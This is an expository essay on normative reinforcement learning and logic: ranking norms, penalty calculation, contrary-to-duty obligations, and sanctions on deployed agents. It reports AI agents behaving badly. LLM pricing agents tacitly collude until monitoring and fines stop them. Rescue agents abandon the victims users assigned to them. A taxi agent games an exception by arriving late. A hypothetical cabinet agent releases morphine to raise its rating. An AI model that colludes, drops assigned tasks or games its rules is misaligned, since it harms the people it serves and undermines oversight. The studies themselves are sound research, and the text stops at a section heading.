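A designer may find it easier to rank norms than to put numbers on them. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan show how to calculate suitable penalties from a lexicographic ordering, in which no gain on a lower norm can outweigh any loss on a higher one. The ordering first keeps the policies with the fewest expected violations of the highest norm, then narrows these to the ones with the fewest expected violations of the next norm, and so on, considering the agent's ordinary reward last. At least one policy remains after every step, so a ranking always gives an answer, whereas there may be no policy that satisfies a set of hard constraints.

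They tested the method on the simulated merchant from their earlier work on restraining bolts. The merchant must reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, stay out of dangerous areas, but every route to the market crosses at least one. With the calculated penalties, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second, even though the route through the second offered more goods.

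The penalty was 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the lower-ranked norm has almost four times the penalty of the higher-ranked one. This is probably because the merchant's income already gives it a reason to go to market, so the deadline needs little extra weight, but the merchant gives up income by avoiding the second dangerous area. Someone who saw only the penalties might easily guess the wrong ranking.

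The calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory for these two norms on a small map.

### Conflicting norms in Pac-Man

That calculation is infeasible in larger environments. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler replaced it with trial-and-error search in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026). They trained neural networks to play Pac-Man in a maze with 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets, and used restraining bolts to subtract a penalty for each violation. One norm forbade eating ghosts. A higher-ranked norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. These norms conflict because an agent that reaches 100 must break one of them. A further set of norms added permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one.

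They compared two standard learning methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the long-term value of each action and picks the best. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly adjusts the probability that the agent will choose each action, in small steps. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. They then trained 20 agents with the best combination and tested each on 10,000 games. The table gives the average number of violations per game.

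| Norms in force | Method | Scored 100 without eating a ghost | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (violations counted anyway) | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% |
| | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% |
| | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% |
| Eat a ghost before scoring 100 | DQN | 0.12 | – | 82% |
| | PPO | 0.06 | – | 83% |
| Both norms | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% |
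| | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% |
| Both norms, blue ghost permitted | DQN | 0.17 | 0.21 | 89% |
| | PPO | 0.05 | 0.40 | 86% |

With PPO, the agents resolved the conflict almost exactly as the ranking required. They broke the higher norm in about 4% of games. Complying with it requires breaking the lower norm once, and they broke the lower norm 1.03 times per game. Some of these violations were unnecessary, since the agents ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games and ate a ghost but still broke the higher norm in 1.6%.

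The DQN agents broke the higher norm in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%, so they broke neither norm in at least half of their games. That is possible only if the game ended before they scored 100. They avoided the conflict in those games by failing at the task, and they won only 18% of all games. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN, because Neufeld and colleagues chose the penalties for this pair of norms using PPO, which had done better in preliminary runs. But it shows that the same norms and penalties can produce very different behaviour under different learning methods.

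When Pac-Man is allowed to eat the blue ghost, the norms no longer conflict, because he can satisfy both by eating only that ghost. The PPO agents still ate the forbidden orange ghost 0.40 times per game. A second set of penalties reduced the DQN agents' violations of both norms, from 0.17 to 0.08 for one and from 0.21 to 0.05 for the other. Some apparent conflicts between norms can therefore result from poorly chosen penalties.

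Agents that learned from images of the screen, rather than from a list of features such as the ghosts' positions, coped with each norm separately but not when the norms conflicted. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delayed penalty for not eating a ghost, which arrives only when the score reaches 100, so the agent has trouble connecting it with its earlier choices.

### The car that stays in the garage

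Neufeld and colleagues rejected a strict (lexicographic) ranking of norms as a way to choose penalties. In their argument, a self-driving car's highest norm is to avoid collisions. Any journey carries some probability ε > 0 of a collision, while staying in the garage carries none. Under a strict ranking, the car must minimize this risk before considering anything else, so it stays in the garage, however small ε is and however urgently its owner needs to travel.

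The cabinet has the same problem if N1 ranks first. Any signature might be forged or belong to another patient's file. If the agent counts a release on such a signature as a violation, every release carries a small risk of being one. A strict agent would keep the drawer shut for every controlled drug and never deliver any on time.

As an alternative, Neufeld and colleagues give each trained policy an overall score:

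(average game score ÷ highest possible score) + the sum over all norms of b^rank × compliance

Compliance is 1 if the agent never violates the norm and falls towards 0 as violations increase. A more important norm has a higher rank, and two norms may have the same rank. The number b sets how strict the ranking is. If b exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem, the best policy is the one that a lexicographic ordering would select. If b is close to 1, all norms count almost equally. Neufeld and colleagues used b = 10.

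This example gives N1 rank 2 and N2 rank 1, and omits the task score, which adds at most 1. Policy A rejects signatures with any irregularity. Its compliance is 0.999 for N1 and 0.5 for N2. Policy B accepts minor irregularities, and its compliance is 0.995 for N1 and 0.99 for N2.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| b = 10 | 99.9 + 5 = 104.9 | 99.5 + 9.9 = 109.4 |
| b = 1,000 | 999,000 + 500 = 999,500 | 995,000 + 990 = 995,990 |

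Policy B is better when b is 10, and policy A is better when b is 1,000. They tie when 0.004b² = 0.49b, or b = 122.5. Neufeld and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pac-Man with the blue ghost permitted. Raising b slightly improved compliance with the higher norm but greatly increased violations of the lower one.

This makes the hospital's decision easier to state, but the hospital still has to choose b, which determines how much gain in compliance with a lower norm justifies a loss on a higher one. With b = 10 and adjacent ranks, a gain of more than ten percentage points in compliance with the lower norm justifies losing one point on the higher norm.

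### What a defender of strict priority can reply

For some norms, any trade-off against other goals is objectionable. A hospital may hold that no improvement in delivery times justifies even one more fatal dose. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with Asimov's laws. There is usually no straightforward way to write such a priority as a single reward without sometimes giving the agent a reason to favour the less important goal. They also see an advantage in ranking goals over setting fixed safety limits. A limit of one collision in a million journeys may be impossible to meet, which would leave no permitted policy. If safety is ranked first, the agent can adopt the safest policy available, and the designer need not know in advance how safe that is.

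Defenders can answer the garage example by adding a tolerance, so the agent ignores small differences on the higher norm. Alcaraz illustrates this with three actions. The first column gives each action's expected result on the norms, where 0 is the best possible, and the second gives its expected reward.

| Action | Norms | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

A strict agent chooses action a. With a tolerance of 0.3, the agent first keeps every action within 0.3 of the best result on the norms, which leaves a and c, and then chooses c for its higher reward. It would not choose b even if b's reward rose to a million. Under a system of penalties, a large enough reward would make the agent choose b.

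The designer has to set the tolerance with care. Alcaraz gave a simulated taxi a tolerance of 1, enough for one certain violation, and it took a forbidden shortcut across the pavement that the strict taxi did not take. Small tolerances also add up over many decisions. Skalse and colleagues prove that with a tolerance τ at each decision and a discount factor γ, the trained agent's total loss on the highest objective is at most

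τ / (1 − γ)

For τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1. It holds however much the agent could gain on lower-priority objectives, but it applies only to the policy the agent eventually learns, not to its behaviour during training.

A designer can also rewrite the norm. Traffic law requires drivers to keep to the speed limit, stop at red lights and drive with care, rather than to minimise the probability of a collision, so they can comply and still use their cars. Similarly, N1 could require the agent to check every signature by a set procedure, so that an undetected forgery would not count as the agent's violation. Strict priority is much more plausible for norms about conduct that the agent controls than for norms about outcomes that it can only make more or less likely.

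These replies largely answer the garage objection, although somebody has to choose the tolerance, as with b. They do not resolve the conflict in the cabinet. At the tenth minute, releasing the morphine certainly violates N1 and waiting certainly violates N2, so a small tolerance makes no difference. If N1 ranks first, the agent waits, exactly as it would if the drawer were locked.

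## What each design does when a norm must be broken or already has been

Suppose the hospital ranks N2 above N1, and the cabinet agent releases the morphine at the tenth minute. The ranking determines which norm the agent breaks, but not what it must do afterwards. N3 requires it to tell the pharmacist at once. N3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies only once the agent has broken N1. Philosophers have known since 1963 that such obligations are hard to express in logic, and they are hard to express in software that treats norms as constraints for the same reason.

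### Chisholm's paradox

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm presented the problem in four sentences about a man named Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

All four can be true together, and none of them follows from the others. A logic of obligation should respect both facts. Standard deontic logic, the best-known system, does not. It writes Op for "p ought to be the case" and adds a few principles to ordinary logic, of which two matter here:

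K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)

D: Op → ¬O¬p

Under axiom K, if a conditional ought to hold and its antecedent is obligatory, then its consequent is obligatory too. Axiom D rules out that the same thing is both obligatory and forbidden. Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them".

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Og | First sentence |
| 2 | O(g → t) | Second sentence |
| 3 | ¬g → O¬t | Third sentence |
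| 4 | ¬g | Fourth sentence |
| 5 | Og → Ot | Line 2 and K |
| 6 | Ot | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O¬t | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O¬t | Line 6 and D |

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Translating line 2 or line 3 differently removes the contradiction but makes that line redundant. If line 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from line 4, because a conditional with a false condition is always true. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1, because in this system anything that follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. The second change also leaves Jones with a duty to announce a visit he is not making.

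The cabinet runs into the same problem if the hospital adds a norm against false alarms, under which an agent that has released nothing improperly ought not to report a breach. Once the agent has released the morphine, N3 requires it to send a report, but the duty not to release the morphine and the norm against false alarms together imply a duty not to send one. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasons this way could derive any duty at all.

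Later logics avoid the contradiction by changing how conditional obligations work. Many of them take O(q | p), "q is obligatory given p", as a basic notion and define it with a ranking of situations. O(q | p) is true if q holds in the best of the situations where p holds. For the cabinet, the ranking might be:

1. The agent releases nothing improperly and sends no report.
2. It releases a drug improperly and reports it.
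3. It releases a drug improperly and does not report it.

A false alarm can rank anywhere below the first situation. The duty to send no report then holds given that the agent has released nothing improperly, and the duty to report holds given that it has. The two no longer clash because they concern different conditions. But logicians also need a rule for when a conditional duty and a fact together yield a duty that binds the agent now, and they still disagree about it.

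Defeasible deontic logic, the system behind the normative supervisor, blocks the step from line 5 to line 6 instead. The norm against false alarms applies only if the logic can prove, as a fact, that the agent has released nothing improperly, and a duty not to release the drug does not prove this. The logic derives both the duty under N1 and the duty under N3. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, defines a violation as a case where something is provably obligatory but not provably true. N1 therefore remains visibly violated while the agent complies with N3.

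### Constraints after they have failed

Let r mean "the agent releases a controlled drug without authorisation". As a hard constraint on a whole run, N1 becomes

□¬r

If r occurs at step 40, this formula is false of the run, and nothing the agent does afterwards can make it true, whether it calls the pharmacist or empties the remaining drawers. A program that searches for a continuation that satisfies the formula finds none. An agent trained to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula has a probability of zero whatever it does, so the formula gives it no reason to prefer one action to another.

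Requiring a norm to hold only with some probability below 1 does not guide an agent that has already broken it. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) discuss a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital and sometimes slips off course. They consider an obligation to avoid a playground in at least 75% of possible runs. This sensibly allows for the slips, but once the drone has drifted over the playground, the obligation does not distinguish between leaving immediately and circling above the children.

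N3 fares no better if the lock works perfectly. Let t now mean "the agent tells the pharmacist" and ○ mean "at the next moment". N3 becomes

□(r → ○t)

If r can never happen, this formula is true of every run, even if the agent has no way to contact the pharmacist. A verification program would return the same result if the hospital deleted N3. This is harmless as long as the lock works.

But the lock controls only the agent. If a thief pries the drawer open or a faulty software update releases the latch, the agent has not broken N1, because it released nothing. N3 as worded then does not apply, so no norm requires the agent to tell anyone that a controlled drug is missing. The hospital can fix this by wording both norms in terms of the state of the cabinet, so that N3 applies whenever a controlled drug has left the drawer without authorisation, whatever the cause.

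A strict implementation would then block the remedy for the violation it was meant to prevent. The four-step procedure from the railway example refuses any action whose result would contain viol⊥, the label for states the system must never enter. While the drug is missing, the result of every action contains that label, including the message to the pharmacist. A programmer could make the check refuse only actions that cause a further violation, but that means admitting that the forbidden state can occur and writing rules for it.

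### Can a formula express a duty to recover?

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that the trouble lies in temporal logic itself, or at least in the obvious way of using it. An agent can violate an obligation without making the system inconsistent, and this sets obligations apart from other constraints. If "A is forbidden" becomes "always not A", then a violation becomes

□¬A ∧ A

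which is never true. A duty that depends on this condition can never arise.

Governatori adds an example modelled on Australian privacy law. A fictional act has three provisions:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it excuses the collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

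Governatori considers an act that forbids organisations to collect personal information without a court order, but lets them make good a breach by destroying the information unread. They may collect medical information only if they are permitted to collect personal information. Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both, then destroys the personal information unread. When Governatori translates the act into temporal logic, with a special operator for breaches that an agent can make good, every formula is true in this case. Yet the organisation broke the law by collecting medical information, because destroying the personal information made up for collecting it without making the collection permitted. About a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, agreed on this without hesitation.

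In a short reply, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blame the translation. Governatori had rendered "A is permitted" as "A will eventually happen", which means something quite different. They propose describing the runs that comply instead of the norms themselves. Applied to N1 and N3, their method sorts runs into three classes:

| Class | Formula |
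|---|---|
| Fully compliant | □¬r |
| Weakly compliant | ◇r ∧ □(r → ○t) |
| Violating | ◇(r ∧ ¬○t) |

Every run belongs to exactly one class. After an unauthorised release, the agent can no longer reach the first class but can still choose between the second and third. For the privacy act, similar formulas classify the organisation's run as violating, as the lawyers did.

Governatori had foreseen this answer and thought it useless, since people must first work out which runs comply and the formulas then only record their conclusions. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, partly meet the objection with an algorithm that takes norms written in defeasible deontic logic, tests every combination of facts for violations and produces a temporal formula that excludes the combinations with violations. The number of combinations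 doubles with each additional fact, but the algorithm needs to run only once, before training.

However, they agree with Governatori that no temporal formula can itself be an obligation. Suppose some formula φ meant "p is obligatory" and was true of exactly the runs that comply. Then ¬φ would mean "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so ¬φ would be true of every run. Both φ and ¬φ would then be true of any run that complied with the obligation, which is impossible.

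They also show that choosing a single standard of compliance can leave one of the norms without effect. If the standard is full compliance, N3 has no effect, because a run that never breaks N1 never triggers it. If the standard is weak compliance, N1 usually has no effect, because any release is acceptable as long as a report follows. They illustrate the second problem with a well-known puzzle in which one norm forbids killing and another requires anyone who kills to do it gently. Under weak compliance, a gentle murderer has done all that the norms require. Weak compliance suits the privacy act, under which destroying the data is an accepted remedy, but not a norm like the one against killing.

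The argument about the two standards assumes one formula and one verdict for the whole set of norms, so separate recovery rules answer much of it. If the hospital evaluates □¬r and □(r → ○t) separately, a run with a reported release violates only the first, while a run with an unreported release violates both, so the hospital can rank them. It must also count a violation of N1 against the agent even when the release is reported, or the agent will treat reporting as enough to make a release acceptable.

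Even separate formulas are too coarse if each gets only one verdict per run. After a single unreported release, both formulas are false for the rest of the run, and the agent gains nothing by reporting the next nine releases. The hospital has to judge each occasion separately and add up the results. Temporal logic can still define what counts as a violation, but something outside it has to count and weigh the violations. A restraining bolt does this by penalizing each one.

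Neufeld found the same weakness in an earlier training method that labeled each action only as compliant or non-compliant. If an agent is already somewhere it shouldn't be, every action counts as non-compliant, so the agent receives the same penalty whether or not it follows the recovery rule. Counting violations separates the two cases, because ignoring the rule yields two violations and following it yields one.

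### The merchant and the bandits

The simulated merchant from the work on restraining bolts offers a direct test. Bandits attack it in the dangerous areas, where it can fight them, give up its goods or try to escape, which always fails in this version. As before, the merchant cannot leave the area around its home without crossing one dangerous area, but it can go round a second, which lies on a richer route to the market. Two norms apply:

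- The merchant stays out of dangerous areas.
- If it is attacked in a dangerous area, it gives up its goods.

In the 2022 study, Neufeld and colleagues worked out the best route under each standard of compliance. The merchant could never leave home under full compliance, while under weak compliance it walked through both dangerous areas and gave up its goods. They chose the routes by hand from the compliant ones because the shielding software they wanted to use was still under development. With the normative supervisor instead of a formula, the merchant gave up its goods in the first area and avoided the second, as intended.

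In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues got the same behaviour from penalties that an algorithm had calculated. Each norm has its own violation formula:

◇(in danger)

◇(in danger ∧ attacked ∧ ¬gives up goods)

To calculate the penalties, the algorithm first lists the policies that would be best under some combination of penalties. For each one it works out the expected reward R and the expected numbers of violations, c₁ and c₂, with later events counting for less. It picks the policy that the ranking of the norms favours, marked here with an asterisk, and looks for the smallest total penalty w₁ + w₂ that makes this policy better than every other one on the list:

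R* − w₁c₁* − w₂c₂* > R − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂

Some invented figures show how this works.

| Policy | Reward | Areas entered | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter one area, give up goods | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Enter one area, fight | 160 | 1 | 1 |
| Enter both areas, give up goods twice | 102 | 2 | 0 |
| Enter both areas, fight twice | 220 | 2 | 2 |

The designer wants the first policy. It beats the second if w₂ exceeds 60 and the third if w₁ exceeds 2. With penalties just above those figures, it also beats the fourth.

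In the study, the penalties were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to give up the goods. During training, the developers made the merchant keep moving towards the market so that it could not stay near home. The merchant entered the first dangerous area, gave up its goods, and went around the second.

The penalty for breaking the recovery rule is thus about 23 times the penalty for breaking the norm it depends on. The likely explanation, as in the invented example, is that a merchant that will have to hand over its goods has little to gain in the second area, so a small penalty keeps it out. The ratio does not mean that resisting bandits is 23 times as bad. The small penalty works only while the large one is in place. In the example, if the designer suspended the recovery rule and set w₂ to zero, the merchant would earn 120 more by fighting its way through both areas,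 and a w₁ of 2 would not stop it. Neufeld and colleagues note that suspending a norm may require recalculating the penalties, though not the list of policies.

Building that list takes the most computation. In the worst case, its length is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, and each norm multiplies the number of states. A laptop processor with 16 gigabytes of memory was enough for the two norms about danger, but the conflict between the market deadline and the dangerous areas took hours to calculate on a larger machine.

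Neufeld and colleagues also included a recovery rule in the 2026 Pac-Man experiments, where they searched for penalties by trial and error. The rule required Pac-Man to give up a turn after eating a ghost. It was added to two conflicting norms, to eat no ghosts and to eat one before scoring 100 points. Agents trained with PPO ate 1.10 ghosts per game and failed to give up the turn only about three times in a thousand games. Agents trained with DQN ate 0.86 and never failed. This was an easier test than the merchant's, since Pac-Man loses a single point by giving up a turn and the merchant loses everything it carries. With the recovery rule, PPO agents won 90% of games, up from 82%, and DQN agents won 77%, up from 18%. The rule doesn't obviously help them win, so the improvement may have come from the new penalties the developers searched for when they added it.

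### Exceptions, justified violations and plain breaches

The morphine case can end in three ways that people often confuse.

The hospital may have written an exception into N1 that lets the agent release a drug in an emergency when no doctor is reachable. An agent that uses the exception breaks no norm, so N3 does not apply, and the pharmacist may never hear about the release unless another norm requires a report.

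If N1 contains no such clause, the agent has broken it, but perhaps with a good enough reason to make this a justified violation. N3 applies, the agent or its supplier has to account for the release, and the hospital may then decide not to impose a sanction.

Finally, the agent may have released the drug to improve its rating. This is a plain breach, and the agent has no defence.

Governatori's privacy act shows why the difference between an exception and a compensated breach matters even when nobody pays a fine. A court order is an exception, and it also makes collecting medical information lawful. An organisation that destroys the data has compensated for a breach but still had no permission, so the ban on collecting medical information still applies. Software that treated every excused act as permitted would get this case wrong. Compensation is also separate from justification, because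 an agent can repair a breach it had no good reason to commit, or have a good reason for one that nobody can repair.

The designs differ in which of the three they can record.

| Design | Exception | Justified violation | Plain breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock on the drawer | Yes, if the lock's rule contains it | No, the drawer stays shut | Only the attempt |
| Supervisor that allows the least bad action | Yes, if its rules contain it | Only if every action broke a norm | No, it removes the action |
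| Log, monitor and human review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties during training | Yes, if it has its own formula | As a violation, without the reason | As a violation, without the reason |

If no rule listed the justification in advance, only a human reviewing the log can tell a justified violation from an unjustified one, and only if the log records the circumstances as well as the release. An automatic fine applies to both, which limits how far the hospital can automate enforcement.

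Penalty-based designs allow exceptions by adding a reward that cancels the penalty. In another of the 2025 tests, Neufeld and colleagues forbade the merchant to cut wood, with a penalty of 88.1, and after 15 steps permitted it to cut wood if it was carrying none. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut wood from the second once the permission applied, and then obeyed the ban again. Since the penalty and the cancelling reward add up to zero, the norms contribute the same amount to the agent's total reward whether it uses the exception or never cuts wood. A designer who wants to know how often the agent uses its exceptions has to log the penalty and the reward separately.

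Whether a design treats breaking a norm as an exception or as a justified violation also affects what the agent does beforehand. When one norm overrides another in defeasible deontic logic, the logic treats the weaker norm as if it did not apply. Neufeld pointed out in 2022 that a designer may still want to punish breaking it, though less severely, to give the agent a reason to avoid such situations. Suppose calling the doctor early lowers the cabinet agent's utility by 1 and reduces the chance of a clash between N1 and N2 from 40% to 10%. If releasing the drug in a clash is an exception and goes unpunished, the agent has no reason to call early. If the punishment is 5, an early call reduces the expected punishment by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 lost by calling, so the agent calls early. The punishment also weakens the incentive to bring about the conditions for an exception,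 which Alcaraz's taxi learned to do by waiting until it was late.

Penalising an agent for doing the right thing seems more unfair when a supplier bears the penalty, as a fine or a damaged reputation, than when a learning agent does. For a learning agent, the penalty is only a number that shapes its behaviour, and the designer can keep it small enough that releasing the drug is still better than letting the patient wait. If a supplier bears the penalty, the hospital could require an explanation of every such release and penalise only those that an earlier call would have prevented.

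### Agents that depart from their tasks

An instruction from a user is an obligation too, and an agent may have reason to break it. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) presents five planning agents that differ in when they depart from an assigned task. Each drives a rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid. The user tells it to rescue one of five victims, each with a deadline of 45 time units. The vehicle holds two people. A norm forbids entering the map's five hazard zones, but nothing physically stops the vehicle from doing so.

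The amoral agent does its task and ignores both the norm and the other victims. The utilitarian agent also detours to nearby victims when its utility formula favours doing so. The deontic agent does only its task but avoids hazards. The utilitarian-deontic agent makes the same detours as the utilitarian agent and avoids hazards. The dutiful agent does the same, but detours only if it can still reach its assigned victim in time, and at most once per mission.

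Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran every agent on the same 1,000 random maps, first with a delay of five time units for each move into a hazard cell and then without it. The table gives the results without the delay, when breaking the norm did not slow the vehicle down.

| Agent | Makes detours | Avoids hazards | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | 63.3% |
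| Deontic | No | Yes | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes, if the task stays feasible | Yes | 81.1% |

The three agents designed to avoid hazards never entered one. When hazards caused no extra delay, the deontic agent lost about 19% of its assigned victims, all of whom the amoral agent saved by driving through. When hazards did cause extra delay, the deontic agent rescued 81.3% of assigned victims and the amoral agent only 72.6%, because the hazards held the amoral agent up past the deadline. Whether an unbreakable norm leads to more deaths in this simulation therefore depends on whether the forbidden route is faster.

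The utilitarian-deontic agent shows that departing from a task for a good cause can be a mistake even by the agent's own standard. It abandoned many assigned victims to pick up someone nearer, yet it rescued fewer people in total than the dutiful agent, 1.36 per mission against 1.54. This is probably partly because it compares its present state only with the state just after it picks up the extra victim. Its formula adds 50 points for a passenger and subtracts 100 for a death, but the comparison leaves out the assigned victim's death if it happens after the pick-up. The dutiful agent's extra check makes up for this. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues present the check as a commitment to the user, but it also works as a longer planning horizon, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

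None of the five agents can commit a justified violation in the full sense. The amoral agent gives the hazard norm no weight, the utilitarian agent treats a hazard as a small disadvantage, and the other three exclude hazardous rescues. An agent that broke the norm only when a victim would otherwise die, and then reported the violation, would be a sixth type. The simulation counts only entries into hazard zones as norm violations. An agent that abandons the victim it was told to rescue lowers the completion rate, but it does not have to explain this to the user.

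## Whether detection and sanctions hold AI agents to norms

If the cabinet agent releases morphine without authorisation to improve its rating and the monitor catches it, the hospital can fine the agent. But software owns no money, and the copy that starts the next shift may have no record of the previous shift. A sanction changes later behaviour only if somebody loses something they value and can act differently as a result.

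### What counts as a sanction

A penalty in training, such as a restraining bolt, shapes an agent's behaviour before deployment. After deployment the penalty no longer applies, so an agent that breaks the norm loses nothing. It complies only as far as the disposition it learned in training carries over to its new circumstances.

A runtime sanction takes something from a deployed agent, such as access to a shared resource, part of its budget or its reputation with other agents. It can deter the agent only if the agent expects the sanction, has a goal the sanction would hinder, and keeps some record of past sanctions between decisions. A language-model agent usually gets its goal from its instructions. If they tell it to serve as many requests as possible, a week's suspension would hinder that goal, but a fine would not unless the instructions also mention money.

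The person or firm that the agent acts for is liable. If the hospital fines the supplier, the supplier can retrain the agent, rewrite its instructions, add a lock or withdraw it. Liability is often hard to prove, however. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) points out that competition law penalises explicit agreements to keep prices high but largely tolerates tacit collusion, where firms reach the same result without an agreement. A firm that tells its pricing agent only to maximise profit may benefit from collusion and leave no evidence that it intended any. The paper therefore proposes requiring firms to certify how their agents behave before using them in markets.

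Deterrence requires someone to compare the expected sanction with the gain from a violation before the act. A runtime penalty meets this condition if the agent responds to it, and liability meets it if the principal does. The expected penalty in training can also exceed the gain, but there the learning algorithm makes the comparison, and it produces a habit rather than a response to a threat. The experiments on language models mostly concern runtime penalties.

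### Sanctions in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written prohibition with monitoring and sanctions in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, make products A and B. One firm makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. Each product sells at

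price = 100 − (total output ÷ 2)

If each firm does the best it can given the other's output, it makes 46.7 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 26.7 of the other, and earns about $1,444 a round. If the firms instead divide the market, with each making 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, each earns $1,800 a round, about $356 more. The firms cannot talk to each other, but they see past outputs, prices and profits, and they keep notes between rounds.

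Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this market under three conditions:

- In the ungoverned condition, each agent's instructions were to maximise its firm's long-run profit.
- In the "constitutional" condition, the instructions also prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that the agents' decisions might be monitored. Nothing happened to a firm that disobeyed.
- In the "institutional" condition, a program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion, such as synchronised changes, and imposed sanctions. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. It could regain good standing by competing again. Every round, a notice told each firm its own status and its rival's.

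The lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630. By the deterrence condition, that is enough to deter collusion if the program fines a colluding firm in more than about 56% of rounds.

The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition. Runs were graded into collusion tiers from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by comparing the firms' specialisation and each product's market concentration with the competitive benchmark. At the benchmark, a firm's cheaper product makes up 64% of its output. A share above about 84% is enough for the severe tier.

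| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Monitoring and sanctions lowered the average tier in all six pairings. The written prohibition lowered the tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini.

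The threat of sanctions alone did not keep the firms compliant. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it acted in 81 of the 90 runs. Most firms therefore did something the program treated as a violation and changed their behavior only afterwards, whereas a rational, fully informed firm that was sure to be sanctioned would not have done it at all. This is acceptable when the violation is an overpriced product, which can be corrected in a later round, but not when it is a fatal dose.

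The experiment probably overstates the advantage of sanctions over a written rule. The notices included advice to diversify across products and showed firms how close they were to recovery, so part of the effect may come from repeated advice. A condition with the notices but no fines would have separated the two. The researchers also used pilot runs to screen out sanction settings that failed to reduce severe collusion, while the prohibition was a single fixed text. The program checked for high concentration and specialisation, which the tier also measures. Still, the difference is large and consistent enough to show that these models, all from 2025, responded much more to a rule with feedback and consequences than to the rule alone.

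### A partial replication and a contrary result

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found a similar ranking in a market where firms choose prices instead of quantities. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise profit and avoid actions that undermine it. Garra measured collusion with an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the price a monopolist would charge.

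| | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty deducted from profits | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |

The penalty grew with a firm's accumulated overcharging and with the estimated chance that a regulator would notice. The agents knew nothing about it, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had worked it out. They apparently learned from their results that high prices did not pay. This shows that a penalty can change agents' behaviour without a warning, but it also means the agents were not knowingly following a norm. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only seven runs.

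Garra's results also suggest that the owner's instructions matter more than the penalty. With a different prompt that encouraged the agents to experiment and reminded them that lower prices usually increase sales volume, the index was −0.166 without regulation. If changing the prompt can remove the collusion, there is a strong case for holding the firm that writes the prompt liable.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports a contrary result from the same kind of pricing game. The agents ran on a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and another copy of the model acted as a "warden" that could fine them. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly, fines reduced the firms' collusive profit only from 0.442 to 0.393, a difference well within the margin of error.

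The fines were too small to meet the deterrence condition. Each firm earned 27.36 a round without fines and would have earned 22.30 under competition, so collusion provided about 18% of its profit. The warden's fines were generally a few per cent of profit, so even a perfectly rational firm would have paid them and kept colluding. The result counts against letting a weak language model set the size of a fine, but it provides little evidence about fines that exceed the gain from collusion.

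### Knowing a norm without complying

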